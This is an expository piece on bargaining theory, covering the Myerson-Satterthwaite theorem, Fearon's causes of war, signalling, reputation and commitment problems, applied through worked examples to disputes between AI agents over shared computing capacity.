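If the seller raises its asking price a by one unit, it gains half a unit in every sale that still happens, but it loses the sale if the bid was only just high enough. The buyer's bids are evenly spread up to 75, so the expected gain and loss balance when (75 − a)/2 = a − v, which gives the seller's rule, a = 25 + 2v/3. The same reasoning, applied to lowering the bid, gives the buyer's rule.

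With these rules the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the range. If a block of server time is worth 30 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, the seller asks for 45 and the buyer bids only 41.7, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 20. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail this way. These are the sales with the smallest gains, so the auction still realises 27/32 (84 per cent) of the total possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better when values are evenly spread.

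A profit-seeking intermediary does worse. If the two sides must trade through a broker, the broker maximises its profit by arranging a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50, which realises half of the possible gains. This matters for AI agents that must trade on a platform whose owner takes a margin.

### Which disputes between agents meet the conditions

The theorem fits two purchasing agents bargaining over one block of server time well, as long as neither can tell beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile. Small changes to the setting can make efficient bargaining possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces every worthwhile sale. But if values in between have even a small positive density, efficiency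 is again impossible.

Inefficiency also shrinks as the number of traders grows. In *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) study how quickly this happens. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that utility is the object's value plus money. They show that efficient trade can then be possible, for example when the parties' utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information.

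The compute dispute does not meet the conditions, because a settlement is always worthwhile. Whether some procedure can guarantee peace depends on what B is hiding. If B hides only its costs, an equal split in the even match gives each side 50, which every type prefers to fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, similarly conclude that in crisis bargaining in general, uncertainty about costs may be fairly harmless, while uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

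Suppose, then, that B hides its strength. A strong B will not settle for less than 50. If every type is sure to settle, a weak B can get the same terms by claiming to be strong, so A must expect to give 50 to both. But A expects 60 − 30s from fighting a B of unknown type, which is more than 50 when s is below one third. No voluntary procedure can then guarantee peace. In general this happens when

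(1 − s)(p_W − p_S)V > c_A + c_B.

When s is between one third and 0.6, A's power to make the final offer causes the fights. If a mediator instead proposed an equal split that each side could only accept or refuse, both would accept it.

### What repeated offers change

Real agents can usually make another offer after a refusal. Suppose again that A does not know whether B's cost of fighting is 10 or 30, and that A opens with an offer of 20. If B refuses, A infers that B probably has the low cost, and would rather offer 40 at once than keep fighting. A high-cost B expects this and refuses the first offer too. As the gap between offers shrinks, A gains less by starting low, and in the limit the two settle almost immediately at about 40.

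This is the Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist cannot keep the price of a durable good high if its customers expect it to cut the price later. The conjecture assumes that A cannot commit to its first offer. If A could credibly do so, the gamble would return, even if the agents exchanged offers in milliseconds.

The conjecture also fails when the private information is about strength. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) models a government that makes repeated offers to a rebel group. Each time the rebels refuse, the two sides fight for a period, after which one side may have won or the war may continue. In the examples below, the government initially believes there is a 75 per cent chance that the rebels are weak, and the war lengths cover only cases where war breaks out.

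| What the rebels hide | Offers per year | Average length | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their costs | 12 | 2 months | 3 months |
| Their costs | 365 | 2 to 3 days | 3 days |
| Whether their chance of winning is 0.49 or 0.51 | 12 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Whether their chance of winning is 0.49 or 0.51 | 365 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Whether the government can defeat them at all | 12 | 15 months | 35 months |
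| Whether the government can defeat them at all | 52 | 12 months | 33 months |

Faster offers nearly eliminate the war when only costs are private, but they barely shorten it when strength is private, even if the two types differ in strength by only two percentage points.

### Why unknown strength prolongs fighting

The bargaining ranges explain the difference. If only B's costs are private, an offer of 40 satisfies both types, and A is willing to offer it even to a high-cost B because A still does better than by fighting. If B's strength is private, A should offer a weak B at most 40, but a strong B needs at least 50. A would regret an offer between 40 and 50 if a weak B accepted it. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the used-car buyer who learns from the seller's eagerness that the car is bad.

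In Fearon and Jin's equilibrium, the side making offers raises them gradually and passes through this region of regret. If weak opponents readily accepted such offers, that side would do better to stop raising them. So in equilibrium a weak opponent almost always refuses, each refusal reveals very little, and the fighting continues. Long fights arise this way only if the side making offers starts out confident enough that its opponent is weak.

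Fighting also provides information directly. Suppose that a weak B has a one-in-five chance of collapsing in each week of mutual sabotage, that a strong B never collapses, and that A is initially 80 per cent sure that B is weak. If B is still standing after five weeks, A should be only 57 per cent sure that B is weak, and after ten weeks only 30 per cent sure, even if A has learned nothing from B's replies to its offers. Fearon and Jin find that when fighting reveals information in this way, wars become more likely to start but also more likely to end in a deal.

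Bargaining becomes harder if the side making offers can go back on an agreement. A weak opponent that accepts a modest offer reveals its weakness and can expect worse terms, so it holds out. In one version of the model, serious bargaining stops until the opponent has survived long enough on the battlefield to persuade the stronger-looking side to make an offer that even a strong opponent would accept. Fey and colleagues find that the power to retract an offer changes nothing, but in their model the accepted offer already leaves the weaker type with its minimum, and the two sides do not learn about each other by fighting.

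Fearon and Jin argue that their model fits the record of real wars, in which years can pass without a serious offer before negotiations suddenly begin. The median civil war since 1945 has lasted eight years. Fearon and Jin also compare two rival explanations with the record. If the parties fight because power is about to shift, they should fight to the finish, yet many wars end in negotiated settlements. If they fight because they have misjudged their chances, they should adjust their demands as they learn, yet war aims often stay fixed for years. These comparisons support the model only loosely, since several causes can operate in one war. Fearon and Jin also say the model is too simple for the durations it produces to be a meaningful calibration.

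Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Long Wars*, reach a more general result for binding agreements. If the amounts that a strong B and an uncertain A each expect from fighting to the end add up to more than the whole prize, no voluntary procedure can make the expected length of the war negligible, however fast the offers come. In the compute dispute, this condition is that s is below one third.

They also find that outside help for B can backfire. Suppose an ally gives B tools that only a strong B can use, cutting A's chance against it from 0.4 to 0.3. Peace then cannot be guaranteed for any s below one half, whereas before the threshold was one third. If the ally instead helps a weak B until A's chance against it falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the two types become so similar that everyone would accept an equal split. Giving a weak B only some of that help is riskier in their model, because a somewhat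 stronger weak type can also hold out for longer.

These results all assume that only one side has private information. If both sides do, *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) predicts a war of attrition, in which each side holds out to prove that it deserves a larger concession. Rapid offers then do not guarantee a quick settlement, even when the private information is only about costs.

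### Disagreement about who would win

Agents may also fight because each is confident of winning, which political scientists call mutual optimism. A fight in the compute dispute destroys 20 units, so A and B can still find a split that satisfies both unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2.

Fearon lists three ways such estimates can conflict. Emotion may bias one side, the situation may be so complex that analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts, or one side may know something the other does not. Only the last is compatible with full rationality if the agents have a common prior. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such agents cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. This is because a rational agent treats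 the other's estimate as evidence about what the other has seen, and revises its own.

Private information can make the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. At s = 0.3, A estimates its chance at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, while a strong B knows its own chance is 0.6, for a total of 1.21. A expects 51 units from fighting and B expects 50, so no split of 100 can satisfy both until A learns what B knows. If B is strong, the estimates add up to more than 1.2 exactly when s is below one third, which is also when no procedure can guarantee peace.

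A fight can happen with less mutual optimism than this. At s = 0.5 the estimates add up to only 1.15 and an equal split would satisfy both agents, but A still prefers to gamble on the low offer. Some political scientists go further and reject mutual optimism as a rational cause of war. They argue that if both sides must consent to a war, each should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign of strength and settle. Others reply that one side can usually start a war alone. This is true in the compute dispute, where a strong B can fight without A's consent.

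Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Its government was willing to compromise, but announcing the quality of its forces would not have helped, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim.

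An analyst can distinguish honest disagreement from private information by asking whether the agents would still disagree after seeing all the same evidence. Two copies of one AI model probably would not, so a dispute between them about their chances suggests that one has private information. Agents without a common prior might well keep disagreeing. Disclosing secrets does not remove that kind of disagreement, but a forecast that both sides trust might. Fearon and Jin similarly suggest that outsiders should supply better military analysis when unfounded optimism is the problem.

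Openness can also carry risks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that more common knowledge of frontier AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war, but that a state might become more worried, and so more dangerous, after learning how far its rival has got.

### Analysing a dispute step by step

1. List what each side knows and the other does not, such as its chance of winning, its costs and how much it values the prize. Mark every unknown that would change the other side's fighting payoff. B's strength belongs in that group, but B's costs do not.

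2. Work out the fighting payoff of each type of the side that receives the offer. These are the only offers the proposer has to compare. Suppose B could also be middling, so that A wins with probability 0.55, A's fighting payoff is 45 and B's is 35. Let the chances of a weak, middling and strong B be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An offer of 20 gives A an expected 51 units, an offer of 35 gives it 54.5, and an offer of 50 gives it 50. A should offer 35, and it will fight only the strong type.

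3. Check whether any procedure could guarantee peace. If only one side has a secret, add the fighting payoff of its toughest type to the other side's average fighting payoff, and compare the sum with the prize. With three types the sum is 50 + 45 = 95, so a peaceful procedure exists, even though A would choose to gamble if it made the final offer.

4. Find out who makes the offers. The check in step 3 does not depend on this, but the equilibrium does, as the table below shows.

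5. Ask what happens after a refusal. If bargaining continues, expect a quick settlement when one side hides only its costs, and possibly a long fight when it hides its strength. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) analyse a bargaining procedure in which private information can lead to a delayed agreement instead of war.

| What A does not know | A makes the final offer | B makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|
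| B's cost, 10 or 30 (even match) | A gambles if the high cost is the likelier | No fight, because B offers A the 40 units it needs |
| B's strength, s = 0.5 | A fights every strong B | There is a peaceful equilibrium in which both types offer A 45 |
| B's strength, s = 0.3 | A fights every strong B | In one equilibrium, A fights three in five strong Bs |

In the last case, a weak B offers A 60 units and a strong B offers 30. A accepts the lower offer only two times in five, which is just rare enough that a weak B gains nothing by imitating a strong one. Other equilibria exist because an offer from the side with private information also carries information.

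Many disputes have too many moves and types to solve by hand. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) present an algorithm that searches for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in any two-player game with finitely many moves. They prove that it works for zero-sum games, but a costly dispute is not zero-sum, since both sides can lose. For games that are not zero-sum, the evidence is experimental, with the algorithm performing well on two classes of them.

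## Judging threats, bluffs and reputations

A strong B could avoid a fight if it could convince A that it was strong. In the earlier case, A makes one final offer without knowing B's type. A offers 50 units if it puts the chance that B is strong above 0.6. Otherwise it offers 20, which a weak B accepts but a strong B refuses, leading to a fight.

### Why A ignores a bare claim

Suppose B can send A a message before the offer. The message is free, does not commit B to anything and cannot be checked. Game theorists call this cheap talk. A weak B would gain 30 units if A believed it was strong, so A learns nothing when B merely claims to be strong.

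Subtler messages also fail to prevent fights. If the initial chance of a strong B is below 0.6, at least one message must leave A's estimate below 0.6, and A responds to that message by offering 20. A weak B would send it only if no other message got a better offer, so every message gets an offer of 20, and the agents fight exactly as often as if B had stayed silent. Fearon proved a result of this kind in 1995.

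Cheap talk can convey information when the two sides' interests are closer. Suppose A and B have settled, and B must now tell A how many units its jobs need next week, with any number from 0 to 100 equally likely. A wants to reserve exactly that number. B wants 5 more as a safety margin, and both dislike large errors in either direction. A cannot trust an exact figure, because B would inflate it. But B can credibly name one of three ranges: below 13.3, from 13.3 to 46.7, or above 46.7. A then reserves the midpoint of that range (6.7, 30 or 73.3 units). If B needs exactly 13.3 units, it would like 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If B wanted only 1 extra unit, it could credibly name one of seven ranges. If B wanted 25 or more extra units, nothing it said would help A.

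Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium in such settings, the sender reports only a range. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In the compute dispute, every type of B wants as many units as it can get, so any range B reports could be an exaggeration. The analysis is different again if B can prove its claims, so that it can hide information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* draws this contrast.

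### Paying in advance

B may be more believable if it loses something by sending its message, or would lose something by backing down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished these two kinds of signal for states. A state can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it backs down, as leaders do when they make public threats that voters will punish them for abandoning.

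Sinking costs cannot signal that B is strong here. A weak B would burn up to 30 units to pass for strong, but a strong B would burn none, because it gets 50 whether A offers 50 or they fight.

Sunk-cost signals work only if a strong B gains from being believed and a weak B loses more than a strong B by sending them. Suppose that once A thinks it knows B's type, the two settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, which gives a strong B 60 units and a weak B 30. Suppose also that B can demonstrate its defences by attacking its own systems, which loses it 5 units if it is strong and 35 if it is weak. A strong B gets 55 by doing so, which is better than the 50 it would get by fighting. A weak B would get only 25 by copying the demonstration, so it settles for 30.

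Bluffing can return when the costs of signaling do not fully separate tough types from weak ones. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which a poor country can build weapons before a rich one decides how much to pay it to keep the peace. If the poor country is probably weak, there is an equilibrium in which a tough type always arms and a weak type sometimes does. The rich country sometimes calls the bluff, and they go to war if the poor country is tough. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders can signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

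### Posting a bond

B can commit to refusing less than 50 units by depositing a bond worth 30 units with a third party. B forfeits the bond if it accepts less than 50, and gets it back if it settles for 50 or more or if the agents fight. A weak B expects 20 units from fighting but would have only 19 left if it accepted 49 and lost the bond, so it now refuses anything below 50, just as a strong B does.

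A can no longer settle with a weak B for a small concession. It can either concede 50 units and keep 50, or fight without knowing B's type. As before, fighting is worth 60 − 30s to A, where s is the probability that B is strong, so A concedes if s is above one third and fights if s is below it.

The same bond can prevent a fight or cause one. At s = 0.5, A would offer 20 and fight every strong B without the bond, but with it A concedes and nobody fights. At s = 0.2, the bond leads A to fight every B instead of one in five, and A's expected payoff drops from 70 to 54. A weak B gets 20 either way, so it loses nothing by trying the bond, and it gains 30 if A turns out to be less confident that B is weak than B thought.

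A milder bond is safer. Suppose B forfeits one unit for every unit the settlement falls short of 50. A weak B then accepts 35, since it keeps 20 after the 15-unit penalty. A's low offer rises from 20 to 35, and A prefers to concede 50 once s exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Chance that B is strong | No bond | Mild bond | Bond of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A fights strong Bs | A fights strong Bs | A fights every B |
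| 0.4 | A fights strong Bs | A fights strong Bs | No fight |
| 0.5 | A fights strong Bs | No fight | No fight |
| 0.7 | No fight | No fight | No fight |

In all these cases both types post the bond, so A learns nothing about B from it. The bond works by making a low offer less attractive to A. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, found the same effect in a model of public commitments whose penalty grows with the shortfall. They also found that a strong type could use a commitment to set itself apart only by demanding so much that war follows. The compute dispute shows why. A would concede up to 70 units to a B it knew to be strong. If only strong Bs posted a bond on a demand between 50 and 70, A would concede that much, so weak Bs would post one too. A weak B has no reason to copy a demand above 70, but A would fight rather than concede that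 much.

Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that public commitments are a tool of coercion and reveal nothing useful, at least when the parties can divide the prize. Earlier models that found a benefit from signalling had mostly assumed an indivisible prize. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model, the private information is about costs, which makes public commitments less dangerous. If A and B are evenly matched and B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30, a bond of 20 makes both types of B hold out for 40 units. A keeps 60 by conceding and expects only 40 from fighting, so it always concedes.

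### Evidence on costly signals

The evidence from international politics is mixed. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007. An audience cost is the penalty that leaders suffer at home for backing down. In the model, raising a country's audience costs encourages it to start disputes in 81 per cent of country pairs, because opponents are more inclined to give way when the country can't easily back down. This is consistent with the view that audience costs help countries coerce their opponents, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

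Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested how people judge such signals. In experiments with 1,707 American adults, one country threatened war over territory at a stated cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely it was to follow through. For both sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more convincing than no cost, but a low cost did not. A low cost did make the threat more convincing when the country would recover the cost by carrying it out. Quek calls these reducible costs, and they include preparations that lower the cost of a later fight. For example, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

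Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment where people played a bargaining game, Quek found that players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that their opponents were no more likely to give way. An analyst should not assume that a signal works just because it works in some equilibrium.

### How a small chance of toughness deters rivals

An agent that expects to meet many rivals may fight one of them, even at a loss, to deter the others. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed how this can be rational, using the example of a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of many towns, one after another.

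Suppose the store earns 2 in a town if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it starts a price war. The competitor gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 by sharing and −0.5 in a price war. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share. The last competitor expects this and will enter whatever happened earlier. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares there too. Reinhard Selten showed that the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first, so the threat of a price war is never credible. He found this result so unintuitive that he called it a paradox.

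Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it enjoys price wars. A competitor enters only if it thinks the store is at least as likely to share the market as to fight. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the estimated probability that it is tough. Starting from one in a thousand, nine doublings raise that probability above one half, and then nobody would enter. So however many towns there are, no more than about ten competitors can ever enter while unsure whether the store is tough. With more than ten towns left, even an ordinary store would fight to protect its reputation, and competitors stay out.

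Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied similar effects in a companion article that describes firms more realistically. Milgrom also pointed out that the store can keep its reputation even if every competitor knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

The effect depends on the store's patience. With these payoffs, an ordinary store gives in at the first challenge if each round matters less than a third as much to it as the one before.

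### Standoffs between agents that may be stubborn

If both sides have reputations to protect, they can end up in a war of attrition, each hoping the other will give in first. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analyse bargaining in which each side may be a stubborn type that never accepts less than its opening demand.

Suppose A and B each demand 60 units, and the pool goes unused until one gives in and takes the remaining 40. Neither can start a fight. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, and each day of delay lowers the value of any agreement by 1 per cent.

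Neither side would offer a compromise in this standoff. If A offered to accept 50, it would reveal that it was not stubborn. B could then hold out for 60 while still appearing stubborn, and A would do best to give in at once. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, the outcome does not depend on who makes them or in what order. Exchanging offers in milliseconds would therefore not end the standoff any sooner.

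An ordinary A must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. Waiting a day costs it 1 per cent of the 40 units it could have, or 0.4. If B gives in during that day, A gains 20. The two balance if B gives in with probability 0.4/20, or 2 per cent a day. In general, if r_A is A's loss of value per day,

B's rate of giving in = r_A × (100 − B's demand) / (A's demand + B's demand − 100).

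B's impatience determines A's rate in the same way. Because only ordinary agents give in, the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. That probability rises from 10 per cent to 27 per cent after 50 days, and reaches 100 per cent after 115. Both agents' probabilities must reach 100 per cent on the same day. If A's did so first, an ordinary B would give in at once, and an ordinary A would have done better to wait for this than to give in shortly before.

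Half of these standoffs end within 17 days, and about one in seven lasts more than 50. Only 1 per cent never end, because that happens only when both agents are stubborn. Yet delay destroys more than 20 of the 100 units on average. An ordinary agent could accept 40 units on the first day and expects no more from holding out, so two ordinary agents expect 80 between them. They lose the other 20, the amount by which their demands overlap, while each waits for the other to give in. If each demanded 80, they would give in at a rate of only a third of a per cent a day and lose about 60 units.

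A difference between the two sides reduces this loss, whereas making stubborn types rarer does not if the sides are identical. Suppose B loses 2 per cent of the value each day and A still loses 1. A must give in at 4 per cent a day to keep B indifferent, while B gives in at only 2 per cent. If neither gave in at the start, A would be known to be stubborn after 58 days and B only after 115. For both to become known as stubborn at the same time, B must give in at the start with probability 0.68. That probability rises to 0.90 if each side has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, and to 0.99 if the chance is one in ten thousand.

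Abreu and Gul show that delay generally disappears in this way as stubborn types become rare, and that exact symmetry is an exception. If each side can also choose from a wide range of opening demands, A ends up with about two thirds of the pool because it is twice as patient. Rubinstein's alternating-offers model gives the same split.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the model in the laboratory and found that people do imitate stubborn types when the experimenters include some among the players.

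### Reputation when agents can be copied and replaced

These models were meant for firms and people, and how far they carry over to AI agents is partly guesswork.

Many copies of one AI model could share a single reputation. Kreps and Wilson's result gives this idea some support, because the chain store they study faces many rivals who all see its earlier moves. About ten rivals would test the store whether it operated in twenty towns or twenty million, so a widely copied AI model would have the most to gain from looking tough. But the store collects the profits from every town, while a copy acting for one firm has no obvious reason to fight so that a copy acting for another firm gets better terms. Whether real copies would do so is conjecture. Rivals also might not treat the copies as one agent, since different principals give them different instructions.

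Logs that rivals can check should make reputations easier to build, since the theory requires later rivals to see what happened earlier. They should also make reputations easier to lose, because Selten's unravelling argument applies again if everyone can see that an agent once gave in and everyone knows that everyone can see it. Both points follow from the model. Logs of an agent's reasoning might also show whether it fought because it was strong or only to impress others, but this is more speculative.

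An agent that can discard its identity after giving in avoids the damage to its reputation that keeps an ordinary store fighting. Rivals might respond by assuming that any unknown agent is weak, or by asking newcomers for a deposit. These are reasonable guesses, but neither Kreps and Wilson's model nor Abreu and Gul's lets a player change its name. The theory does support the related prediction that an agent whose identity will soon be retired has little reason to accept losses to build a reputation, and should give in early.

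A model update could make an agent's record irrelevant even if the agent's name stays the same. Suppose rivals would give an unknown model a 0.001 probability of being tough, but a long record has raised their estimate for this model to 0.5. If they think there is a 40 per cent chance that an update has made the record irrelevant, their estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.3. The 40 per cent is invented, and a real figure would require measuring how much of a model's bargaining behaviour survives an update. Announcing an update in advance might also prolong a standoff, if B expects A's next version to be less stubborn and waits for it.

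## Checking whether an agreement will be kept

Suppose A and B have no secrets from each other and have agreed on an even split. They may still fight if nobody can enforce the agreement, because each has to expect the other to break it as soon as the other would benefit from doing so. An analyst therefore needs to check, at every later point where a party could back out, whether that party would gain by it.

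### When repetition is enough

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce an agreement themselves, by refusing to cooperate with a party that breaks it. For example, in one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents get 3 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent might cooperate until the other defects, and then defect in every later round.

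Let d be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Defecting yields 5 at once and 1 in every round after that. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating once, divided by the gap between the cheat's payoff and the payoff under punishment. In the grabbing game, the threshold is (70 − 50)/(70 − 40), or two thirds. That assumes each round brings a new pool and the loser of a fight can play again.

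The weight d also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that cares fully about the future but has a 40 per cent chance of being replaced after each round has a d of 0.6, so it would cooperate in the first game and grab in the second. Slow detection raises the d needed for cooperation. If a defection in the first game goes unnoticed for one round, the cheat collects 5 twice, and d has to be at least 0.71. If both agents know which round is the last, they will defect in that round and therefore in every earlier one, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain store example.

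The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. That includes cooperation, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. So is an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every other round, once d exceeds about 0.84. A then averages 4 and B only 1.5, but B accepts this because it would get 1 per round under permanent defection. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but to predict it, an analyst also needs to know what the agents expect of each other, for example from their past dealings.

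Repetition cannot help if one side can eliminate the other, because the eliminated side cannot retaliate in the next round. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the compute dispute, whoever wins a surprise grab keeps the pool for good. With d at 0.5, a grab is worth 150 units and keeping the deal is worth 100. With d at 0.9, a grab is worth 790 and keeping the deal is worth 500. Greater patience (a higher d), which supported cooperation before, now makes grabbing more attractive.

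### The advantage of striking first

In the grabbing game, each agent prefers a settlement to a surprise grab only if it gets at least 70 units, but there are only 100 to divide. Fearon's general condition is that no split is self-enforcing when the attacker's advantage is worth more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Here A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks and 0.2 if B does, a difference worth 60 units, while the combined costs are 20. If a surprise attack succeeded with probability only 0.55, each agent would need 45 units, and any split that gave A between 45 and 55 would hold.

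Fearon distinguishes this from two other things that people call an offensive advantage. If attacking merely uses fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, cautious parties may become less willing to fight.

He doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often leave fewer settlements that both sides would keep, which makes secrets or hard-to-divide prizes more likely to lead to war.

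Fear can lead to the same result when the advantage is smaller. Suppose a surprise grab succeeds with probability 0.58, which gives the attacker 48 units and the victim 32. Each agent now prefers to keep the deal if the other does. But an agent that expects to be attacked does better by grabbing too, since a mutual grab gives it 40 units instead of 32. It should grab if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so.

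In what Baliga and Sjöström call the Hobbesian trap, a few rivals that would attack in any case can set off a chain of attacks. Fear of these rivals leads the agents that lose least from fighting to attack, which gives the next most nervous agents a reason to attack, and so on. Talking may help because both sides want to avoid the fight. Fearon thinks that two states could easily talk their way out if coordination were their only problem.

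### When one side is getting stronger

In the next example, surprise plays no role, and A and B contest 100 units in each of two periods. A would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance falls to 0.2 in the second. Whoever wins a fight in the first period takes all 100 units in both periods. Each side still loses 10 units in a fight and values the two periods equally.

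Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to A. To keep the peace, B can give A at most the whole pool in the first period, which is 100 units. In the second period a fight would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to A, so if B makes the final offer, A gets 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to A, and it attacks. For A to prefer peace, its later chance p would have to satisfy

100 + 100p − 10 ≥ 130,

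so p must be at least 0.4.

Both agents would prefer a deal that gives A 70 units in each period to a fight now. A would get 140 in total, and B would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from fighting. But B could get 70 by fighting in the second period, so it would not settle for 30 then. For the deal to hold, B would have to bind itself in advance, for instance through a contract that a court will enforce or a program that A can inspect.

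If A could make the final offer in the second period, it would get 30 units instead of 10, and peace would be worth as much to it as fighting. So when A's later chance is between 0.2 and 0.4, the outcome depends on who makes the offers. Below 0.2, no procedure can keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than a fight would destroy.

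Fearon stresses that in this kind of war, A and B agree completely about their chances, and neither is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it fears a later attack.

The length of the future matters as well. If B makes every offer and the fall in A's chance is permanent, peace requires that

(number of later periods) × (fall in A's chance) ≤ A's present chance of losing.

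If there is one later period, A can tolerate a fall of 0.3 in its chance of winning, but if there are ten, a fall of more than 0.03 before the next offer makes it attack. Whether A attacks therefore depends on how quickly its chance falls. If it drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in one step with ten periods to go, A fights. If the same drop is spread evenly over the ten periods, B can always offer enough to keep the peace, starting with all 100 units and ending with 30.

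B can try to make up the shortfall in other ways. It could borrow 20 units and pay A more now, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that a lender would also have to trust B's promise to repay. B could instead give up some of its future strength by handing A enough hardware to keep A's later chance at 0.4. B could then expect 70 units from peace, which is still more than the 50 from fighting. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

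The historian A.J.P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear probably made them more willing to take risks but was not the only cause of the war.

Powell's example of Britain in the 1930s suggests a way to tell a commitment problem from a private-information problem. If private information is the obstacle, a settlement should become easier as the parties learn about each other. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

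Powell also describes a slower route to war, which needs no shift in power. Suppose A and B are evenly matched over 20 periods, and each has to spend 2 units per period guarding against the other. If each side's share is 1,000 units before losses, peace is worth 1,000 − 40 = 960 to each. A single fight that ends the need for guards, and in which each side loses 10 units, is worth 1,000 − 10 = 990. Comparing an agreement with fighting should therefore include whatever both sides must spend on watching each other to keep the agreement in force.

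### Settlements that change who is stronger

A settlement can itself shift power between the agents. If they are dividing computing capacity, for example, an agent could use the units it wins to prepare for the next dispute. Baliga and Sjöström analyse an example that applies directly. Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the pool, and that B starts with 10 units. Its chance of winning is then 0.54, so it expects 44 units from fighting and wants more than it has. But every unit A concedes also makes B more likely to win. B would be satisfied only once it held 66.7 units, and A would rather fight than let B hold more than 64. If B had started with 20 units, A would have let it hold up to 68, and they could have settled.

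Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

The trap is less severe if the parties can trade in small steps. In later work that Powell summarises, Fearon showed that they need not fight if small concessions produce only small changes in power. The weaker bargainer makes one small concession at a time, and each secures another period of peace. This works only if the receiver waits between concessions or needs time to put the new resources to use. For example, if B needs a month to install new hardware, it cannot attack with that hardware today.

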